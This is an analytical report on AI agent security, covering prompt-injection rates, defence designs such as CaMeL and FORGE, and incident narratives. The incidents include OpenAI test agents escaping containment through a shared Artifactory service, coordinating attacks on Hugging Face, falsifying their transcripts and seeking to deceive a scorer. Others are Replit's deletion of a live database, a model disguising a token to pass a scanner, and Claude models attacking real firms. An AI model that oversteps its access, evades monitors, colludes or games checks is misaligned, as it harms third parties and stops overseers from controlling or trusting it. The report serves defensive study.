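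OpenAI has published less detail. For GPT-5.5 it gave one score for resisting known attacks, 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely followed injections typed directly into a chat but did worse when they came through tools and outside content.

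Trajectory Labs, an independent tester hired by Anthropic, tried 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. Even if the attempts had been independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 0.4%, and repeating one scenario ten times provides less information than testing ten different scenarios. In a public challenge described by Willison (2026), about 6,000 attempts failed to make an email assistant running Opus 4.6 reveal its secrets. He still advises against using such a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

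OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human testers in scenarios from Gray Swan's public competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. A low success rate among human testers may therefore rise once attackers have similar tools.

Even a very low success rate matters at scale. If each hostile text has a 0.1% chance of success and a company's agents read 10,000 of them, the expected number of successes is 10, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, the chance that all 10,000 fail is about 1 in 22,000.

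Attempts are not independent. If Opus 4.5 had faced a separate 4.7% risk each time, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded in 99% of cases, but the measured figure was 63%. Apparently some targets resist nearly every attempt while others fail repeatedly. The average of ten successes could therefore come from many companies with none and a few with dozens.

In Gray Swan's competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants did not run out of working attacks. Because they could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to cause, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* treats its rates as upper limits for a single exchange. Most documents an agent reads are harmless, so 10,000 ordinary documents would not produce ten successful attacks. The competition mostly tested models rather than whole products.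 A newer Gray Swan contest, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, targets the harnesses that companies use.

### When layers fail together

Developers often combine imperfect safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. For two layers, *A* and *B*, the probability that both miss an attack is

P(*A* misses and *B* misses) = P(*A* misses) × P(*B* misses, given that *A* missed).

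If two layers, *A* and *B*, each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If *B* misses exactly the attacks that *A* misses, 10% get past both, so the second layer adds nothing. Multiplying the two published miss rates is therefore correct only when the failures are independent.

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, people and the classifier judged the same 1,053 commands. The classifier missed 116 of them and the testers missed 910. If those misses had been independent, both would have missed about 910 × 116 / 1,053 = 100 commands, but both missed 110. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. Adding a human reviewer would therefore have caught 6 more commands, rather than the 16 expected if the misses were independent.

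In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. If the reviewer accounts for the whole difference, it let through about 31% (5.83 / 19.03) of the attacks that had already fooled the model. Operators need this rate, and testing the reviewer on ordinary dangerous commands would not measure it. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

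A second model that reads the same text is a weak check on the first, because an attack that beats one model often beats others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and tested them on the other models. The attacks worked 44–81% of the time, depending on the model.

Anthropic tries to reduce this dependence by limiting what the auto mode classifier can read. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not web pages, files or the agent's explanations, so text on a web page can mislead the agent but cannot directly influence the classifier. This limit also means the classifier often cannot tell where the agent got a value, such as the name of a job to cancel. In the phishing exercise, the hostile text was in the user's own message, which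 both layers read.

A persuasive prompt does not weaken a file restriction or an egress rule, which fails for other reasons, such as a kernel flaw or a configuration mistake. When one of these controls is combined with a defense that a prompt can defeat, multiplying their failure rates is therefore a more reasonable way to estimate how often both fail. The failures become dependent again if the prompt persuades the user to change the rule.

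### Separating the plan from untrusted text

Some designs try to limit what an injected instruction can influence, so that security does not depend on a model recognising the instruction. CaMeL, introduced in 2025, does this by dividing the agent between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack.

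The first model reads only the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that queries the database, requests a summary and sends the result to Julie. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. The second model writes the summary from the applicants' records but cannot use tools. An instruction hidden in one record may distort the summary, but it cannot make the system email an attacker because the program contains no such step.

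In the notation for guarantees, *P* is the property that every tool call follows the plan, *A* is an attacker who controls everything the tools return, and *T* includes the interpreter. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. CaMeL can also record where each value came from and block private data from being sent to a recipient who isn't allowed to read it, if someone has written a policy for this.

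The guarantee for one agent does not extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the applicant task to three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it trusted an instruction that came from the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

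Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem arises in any hierarchy where agents call other agents as tools, provided that at least one tool returns untrusted data and an agent can pass any tool's result to another. Some user request will then let the untrusted data influence an agent's plan, even if every agent uses CaMeL. Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter blocks tool results from entering the instruction channel.

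Screen-operating agents are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before choosing each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which one model writes a plan with many branches in advance, and a second reads the screen to choose among them. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker cannot add a new branch but can mislead the second model into taking a harmful one. In one demonstration, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice led the agent to an attacker's website.

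### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control lets the agent plan as it works but restricts its actions according to what it has read. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which records who may see it, and an integrity label, which records how trusted it is. When an agent combines several pieces, the result gets the strictest confidentiality label and the lowest integrity label. Once an agent has read a private file and a public web page, the information it works with is therefore treated as private and untrusted. The agent may not send that information to an outsider or use it to justify an important action.

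These labels can stop an agent from finishing its work. After it reads one untrusted page, everything it produces counts as untrusted, including harmless steps the user wanted. FIDES, the design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), reduces the problem by hiding some tool results from the planning model. *APPA* (2026) adds ways for an agent to recover after reading untrusted data. It completed 64.2–91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

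A less restrictive rule blocks an outgoing message only if the message depends on both untrusted content and private data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that enforces this rule by recording which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced each action. In the paper's example, an agent summarises a supplier's document that contains an instruction to send internal data to a stranger. FORGE blocks that message, but the agent may still send private data to the user, or a summary of public documents to an outsider.

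This rule would not have stopped the phishing exercise. The credentials were private and the destination was outside, but the instruction came from the user, so it counted as trusted. A stricter rule against sending credentials to any outside address would have blocked the upload no matter who asked for it.

### The cost in completed tasks

For further comparison, *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a defence that forbids chosen pairs of actions, and *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions. Arrows in the table show how results change when the defence is added.

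| Defence | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Five models | 21.6 points fewer on average | 12.9% → 0.2% |
| FIDES rules in FORGE | GPT-4o | 83.7% → 33.2% | 14.1% → 0.6% |
| FORGE's own rules on the origin of data | GPT-4o | 83.7% → 62.5% | 14.1% → 0.9% |
| Forbidden pairs of actions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (tasks), Haiku 4.5 (attacks) | 8.6 points fewer | No data theft; 18 other attacks |
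| PIGuard filter | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 89.5% → 54.4% | Fixed attacks 0%; adaptive attacks 8.2% |

The rows do not form a ranking because the models and tasks differ, and CaMeL's two figures come from separate benchmarks. Palumbo and colleagues also programmed the FIDES rules themselves to compare them with their own rules. Even so, the filter reduced the number of completed tasks by more than CaMeL did on average, and attackers who adapted to the filter still got past it.

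CaMeL seems to reduce performance less as models improve. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and separating the agents' instructions from their data added less than one point to it. A cautious model can also perform poorly without CaMeL. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the security benchmark, possibly because it identified the setting as a test of prompt injection.

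Enforcement can even help agents complete tasks when the rules match the job. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the share of completed tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. It blocked actions that broke the airline's policy and told the agent why, so the agent could correct its mistake.

### Cases the designs leave open

All of these designs depend on correct labels and rules. The FIDES evaluation marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but an operator does not know in advance where an attack will appear. *SPA* (2026) points out that systems with separate policies for each tool are only as secure as those policies. In *Bounded Agents*, four of the successful attacks could delete files because the list of forbidden pairs did not include reading followed by deleting.

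A monitor also has to cover every action. FORGE does not cover programs that open network connections without going through the software it monitors, a serious gap for a coding agent that can write such programs. In its tests, the remaining attacks affected the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE did not check. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that tracking rarely covers a whole system, and that designers often relax it to keep the system usable. An outer sandbox with egress control can cover part of the gap.

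The hardest tasks to protect are those in which untrusted text is supposed to determine what the agent does. A user who asks an agent to deal with the requests in an inbox cannot specify every action beforehand, and a plan that ignores the emails would be useless. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no added defence, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had fully specified the task and 66.7% when the user had left the most to the agent.

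## The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to attack practice targets, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They exploited previously unknown software flaws, but they also relied on a service and a login that OpenAI had given them for ordinary work.

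### The test environment

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the safety filters that its products use to block hacking.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container inside a virtual machine. The container had ordinary tools such as a shell and Python but no direct internet access. Many tasks need extra software, so the containers could reach Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies for the agents. Many containers logged in to it with the same credential.

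When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called this environment "highly isolated". The containers had no direct connection to the internet or to each other, but they all connected to Artifactory, which had internet access. This made Artifactory a potential confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. An agent that could make it fetch a web page could reach the internet, and an agent that could write to it could leave messages for other agents.

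### May to 7 July: the first message board

Agents began misusing Artifactory during training. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but the attempt left a file on the service. Four days later, an agent whose task lacked a necessary file left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. They did not need to exploit a software flaw to do this, because the shared credential let them write to Artifactory.

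By 26 May, agents were exploiting a flaw that made Artifactory send web requests for them, partly by using information from the board. An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time, but the tests and training continued. On 11 June, OpenAI started training the model that would later lead the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI trained this model to persist at difficult tasks and work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. During training, the model had access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier models had left.

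On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. Over the following days, they installed scripts that let them run commands on it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

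Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised administrator account and the agents' scripts. The responders took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw behind the administrator access, removed the shared credential from new runs and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI paused several tests during this work and resumed them on 7 July. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. The response leaders did not know the board existed or understand its importance, although responders had identified it eight days before the alert.

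### 8 to 13 July: the attack

Within a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt service. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board in Artifactory by writing messages as folder names. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access in the virtual machines around their containers. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but the agent got around them by exploiting Artifactory. The same day, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet without a login, which gave them a base outside OpenAI's network. The agents controlled only that customer's container and did not break Modal's own isolation.

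An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and posted them on the board. Early the next day, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's processing servers return some of their own files, which contained production credentials. By that afternoon, agents could run commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level control of several clusters (groups of connected machines).

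Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's processing servers, gained root access to at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's internal network, databases and staff messaging. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test.

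The best count of the agents involved comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. The unreleased model ran about 95% of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

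Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a language model to sort through its security alerts, and cut off the agents on 13 July. The last agent action it recovered came about 46 hours after the first command on its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack commands. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

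### 16 to 20 July: how OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Agents were meanwhile still running inside OpenAI. On 13 July, some had stolen the key that Artifactory uses to sign its access tokens, which let them create administrator credentials at will. They left it in a part of Artifactory that other agents could read. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found the key and used it to regain administrator access. The same day, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape Artifactory's container and take control of the machine beneath it.

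Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems happened after the company had a warning. According to OpenAI's timeline, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud vault, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. They took over the machine running Artifactory at 15:59. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

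On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the intrusion, so OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day.

Stopping the agents completely took longer. On 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work using the responsible family of models, but it then found another version and shut that down on 29 July.

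### Which boundaries held

| Boundary | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Failed | Agents gained root access in the virtual machine around it |
| Parent virtual machine | Taken over from inside; no reported escape through the hypervisor | Agents left through the network instead |
| Network block | Held against a direct connection, then bypassed | Artifactory made the connection for the agents |
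| Shared service | Failed repeatedly | Agents used Artifactory to exchange messages, reach the internet and run commands |
| Credentials | Failed | Agents turned a shared login into administrator access, then stole a signing key |
| Monitoring | Detected the activity but did not stop it in time | Runs continued after 27 June and resumed after 5 July |

The incident is weak evidence about the strength of virtual machines. OpenAI does not report that any agent broke through the hypervisor, but the agents had little reason to try because they had an easier way out, which a stronger hypervisor would not have closed.

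Willison (2026) points to JFrog's release notes, which list eight Artifactory flaws credited to OpenAI. Repairing the first did not fix the underlying problem, which was that supposedly isolated agents could all send requests to a program with internet access. Artifactory was also never designed to keep its users apart. METR found that agents could see which packages others were fetching, which is how some of them first noticed the other agents.

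An attack can also spread to other sandboxes through a shared service. Agents replaced the stored copy of a trusted container image (the template from which a container starts) with their own version. OpenAI found no sign that any run had used it. If one had, the agents' code would have started automatically inside an environment they had never entered.

Removing the shared credential in early July did not prevent the second message board, because agents could create folders in Artifactory without logging in. At Hugging Face, the processing servers held production credentials in their own settings. A credential broker would have kept those keys out of the agents' reach.

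Agents also developed a way to falsify the records of their own work, making a transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found altered outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them remained visible. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's monitors use different records from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI does not count a false output as altering the log. The difference matters to anyone who relies on such transcripts to reconstruct what a contained agent did.

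### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That share is higher than 22%, possibly because models sometimes obtained flags in unintended ways. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason more on a task.

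Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first statement gave the same explanation. METR had access to the agents' written reasoning and found a different main motive. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce the answers. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of deceiving it.

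OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had on the first night, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But the agents recognised that they were breaking rules. One wrote that harming real infrastructure was unauthorised and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message worked much like a prompt injection, although it came from another agent pursuing a similar goal. A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to join.

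### A fault in the sandbox, the training or the response?

In the TechRadar article that applied the sandbox scoring scheme to the incident, Coder's chief executive calls the escape a red herring, arguing that many sandboxes are badly built and that a properly configured one would have led to a very different outcome. The chief executive has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but much of the evidence supports it. OpenAI gave models it was testing for hacking ability access to a service that was connected to the internet, and gave many of them the same login. A fixed collection of packages on a server without internet access would have closed the main route out, but it would also have ruled out some tasks that needed other software. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist also considers containers too weak a boundary.

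Configuration does not fully explain the intrusion. The TechRadar article describes a proxy inside the sandbox that the agent bypassed, but Artifactory ran outside the agents' containers, and the agents sent their traffic through it. Placing a proxy outside the sandbox is standard advice, and JFrog and OpenAI were both unaware of several of the flaws, so an operator who followed that advice carefully could have had the same problem.

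Another explanation is that OpenAI trained its models to behave this way. Willison (2026) suspects that the key to what went wrong is that the misconduct began during training. The models learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful results, which makes the behaviour that produced them more common. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received the reward. OpenAI later found that agents had probed their surroundings in this way more often as one of the training runs behind the unreleased model progressed. In *What Happened*, thezvi criticises OpenAI for repairing Artifactory but continuing to train the models that had used the message board.

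After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, first with the brief, generic instructions used in research and then with the harness and instructions from its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate can be more than 100 times lower with the product harness and instructions. If that reduction had applied equally to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about 7 would have remained. The number might have been lower still, because agents drew each other into the attack.

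The result is preliminary. "Can fall" does not describe an average, and OpenAI's technical report attributes the effect to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the Codex harness in another. A hundredfold reduction is also not enough if one success can expose the whole network. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and a single message was enough to start the board. Still, the finding suggests that OpenAI gave up a protection it could easily have kept. A test of hacking ability cannot run behind a filter that blocks hacking, but instructions to stay within the test environment need not reduce a model's score on legitimate attacks.

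Critics of OpenAI's response have the clearest case. Staff saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in May. On 27 June, two weeks before agents first ran a command at Hugging Face, responders knew that agents were using Artifactory as a route into the network but let the run continue. In July, OpenAI treated a takeover of the service as a flaw to patch and restarted the tests two days later. The Decoder notes that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI concedes that it should have acted sooner on some early signals.

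Better training would have reduced the number of agents that tried to get out, and a better sandbox would have made it harder for them to succeed, but neither could have guaranteed that no agent found an unknown flaw. Even without knowledge of such flaws, stopping the tests on 27 June required only a rule that an agent outside its intended boundary is a reason to stop.

### What outside investigators could check

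Much of the public record comes from the two companies involved. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted credits for using OpenAI's models. It estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth.

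METR's investigation was limited to seven questions that OpenAI agreed to and a period that OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover how the behaviour originated in training or the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. It also did not assess whether the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how well OpenAI responded or whether its remedies were adequate. METR's findings are therefore strong evidence about what the agents were trying to do, but they do not independently confirm OpenAI's account of which containment measures failed.

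OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced its choices about drafting and redaction.

The investigators could not run the unreleased model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also had far more text than three people could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception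 clear. METR found no specific case of Sol lying in the analysis, but is not confident that it would have detected one.

The data was fairly complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July. But many transcripts lacked short passages, and the investigators never learned why a large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

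Hugging Face's CEO, Clement Delangue, also asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the US computer fraud law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. A reader replied that prosecutors were able to prove intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness.

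### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring all work in the affected research environment to run in microVMs, initially with no outbound network access. It blocked the environment's access to Artifactory and later removed the service from it. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of the models derived from it.

MicroVMs address the first failure in the chain, the escape from the container. They would not have closed the route through Artifactory, so the network changes matter more. High-risk work now has two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one for the surrounding cluster, and OpenAI wants each to hold if the other fails. It has also added controls to prevent a compromised machine from changing its own network rules. Agents did something similar on 19 July, when they created new entry points that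 may have exposed part of OpenAI's infrastructure to the internet.

The new rules also prohibit indirect internet access for high-risk work, including access through another service, but some of this work may still use a store of cached web content. Agents could exploit such a store as they did Artifactory. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. Agents found covert channels in its later microVM tests, which suggests that shared components remain the main difficulty.

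OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from this one.

Detection helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. If that schedule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, well before the agents had finished reading the 956 secrets.

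The schedule might not have helped on 27 June, when responders recognised that the alert was real but judged that the run could continue. OpenAI is therefore writing rules on which behaviour requires a pause and who may order one. It is also building tools that can halt all tests of a given kind at once, and is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

OpenAI is changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help. Removing the impossible tasks would also help, but METR notes that it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable, so some impossible tasks are likely to remain in tests like ExploitGym.

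## Other incidents in laboratories and deployed products

The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of cooperating agents and several previously unknown software flaws. Most other published incidents from 2025 and 2026 involved a single agent, and few of these agents had to defeat a sandbox. Some misused access their operators had given them, and others found an internet connection that nobody knew was open.

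### Damage through valid access

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a browser-based service for creating and running software. After he told the agent to make no more changes without permission, it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

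The agent had permission to write to the database, and Lemkin's instruction was only text in the conversation. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent needed a database to do its job, but it did not need the live one. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

Claude Mythos Preview caused milder damage of the same kind inside Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that a user asked the model to end one evaluation job and it ended several. If the model had only had permission to stop the named job, it could not have ended the others. It also published internal code on GitHub, which its user had not intended.

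OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two near misses with a model built to work alone for long periods. In one, all the model's commands were hanging, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it took effect. In the other, a machine the model had been using was missing, and the model logged in to the same user's other machines without a good reason. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines but failed. OpenAI's new monitor missed both episodes, so in the second, the limit on the model's access, rather than the monitor, protected the other employees' machines.

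Outsiders can also exploit an agent's valid access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites security testers who put malicious instructions in an email and got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal a user's sensitive information without the user's knowledge. As in the Claude Cowork case, the agent was allowed to read the data it leaked.

### Two models that left their sandboxes

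Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that an early version of the model escaped from a sandboxed computer. Researchers had told it to try to escape and message the researcher running the test. It gained internet access and emailed the researcher. According to Futurism, it also posted about its success on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

The failure was in the restrictions on one test machine, which was separate from the system running the model, according to a footnote by Anthropic. The model did not reach any internal Anthropic service or its own weights, which it would need to operate independently of the company. Because the researchers had told the model to escape, its success is evidence of ability, like the results of SandboxEscapeBench. The public posts are better evidence of what the model tends to do unprompted.

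A long-running OpenAI model escaped its sandbox without being told to while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had found a method that improved on earlier results. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which call for a pull request on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then opened the request.

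The contest's instructions had much the same effect as a prompt injection, although no one wrote them to mislead an agent. A better sandbox would have stopped the upload. A more restricted credential might have too, because opening a pull request requires a GitHub login, but OpenAI does not say which account the model used.

OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one of the six while another company was evaluating the model. The published method did no apparent harm.

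In another task, the same model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a login token, so the model disguised the token and wrote that it did this to get past the scanner. OpenAI suspended use of the model and built a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because each step can look acceptable on its own. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

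### Tests with an open internet connection

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three in which Claude models broke into real organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In all four, the model had to retrieve a flag in what the prompt described as an offline simulation, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the environments.

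In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in all four affected runs, although it recognised each time that the system was real. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so it was available. The model used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

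A working network block would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic believes. Giving the models narrower credentials would have helped little, because they used credentials they had found or stolen. It is harder to say whether a better model would have behaved differently, and Anthropic changed its view on that question within six weeks.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Claude had written that it was in a simulation, and the company largely accepted this. By September, Anthropic had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and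 biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The reruns also weakened the most encouraging result from July. The research model had stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when researchers added signs to its instructions that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the original prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to target.

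Anthropic then built a simulated version of the PyPI exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true. The 30% may therefore overstate how often they would act this way on the real internet.

Anthropic's new live monitors reliably block behaviour like that in the original PyPI attack, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the attack. That monitor also accepted the argument that the model was in a simulation. Both layers relied on the same text, so they would have failed together.

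GPT-5.6 Sol also acted on the public internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI reports that the model reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly readable, and opened accounts with outside network services. The institute regarded these actions as unsanctioned, although the model was trying to complete its assigned exercise.

### Ordinary tasks on real websites

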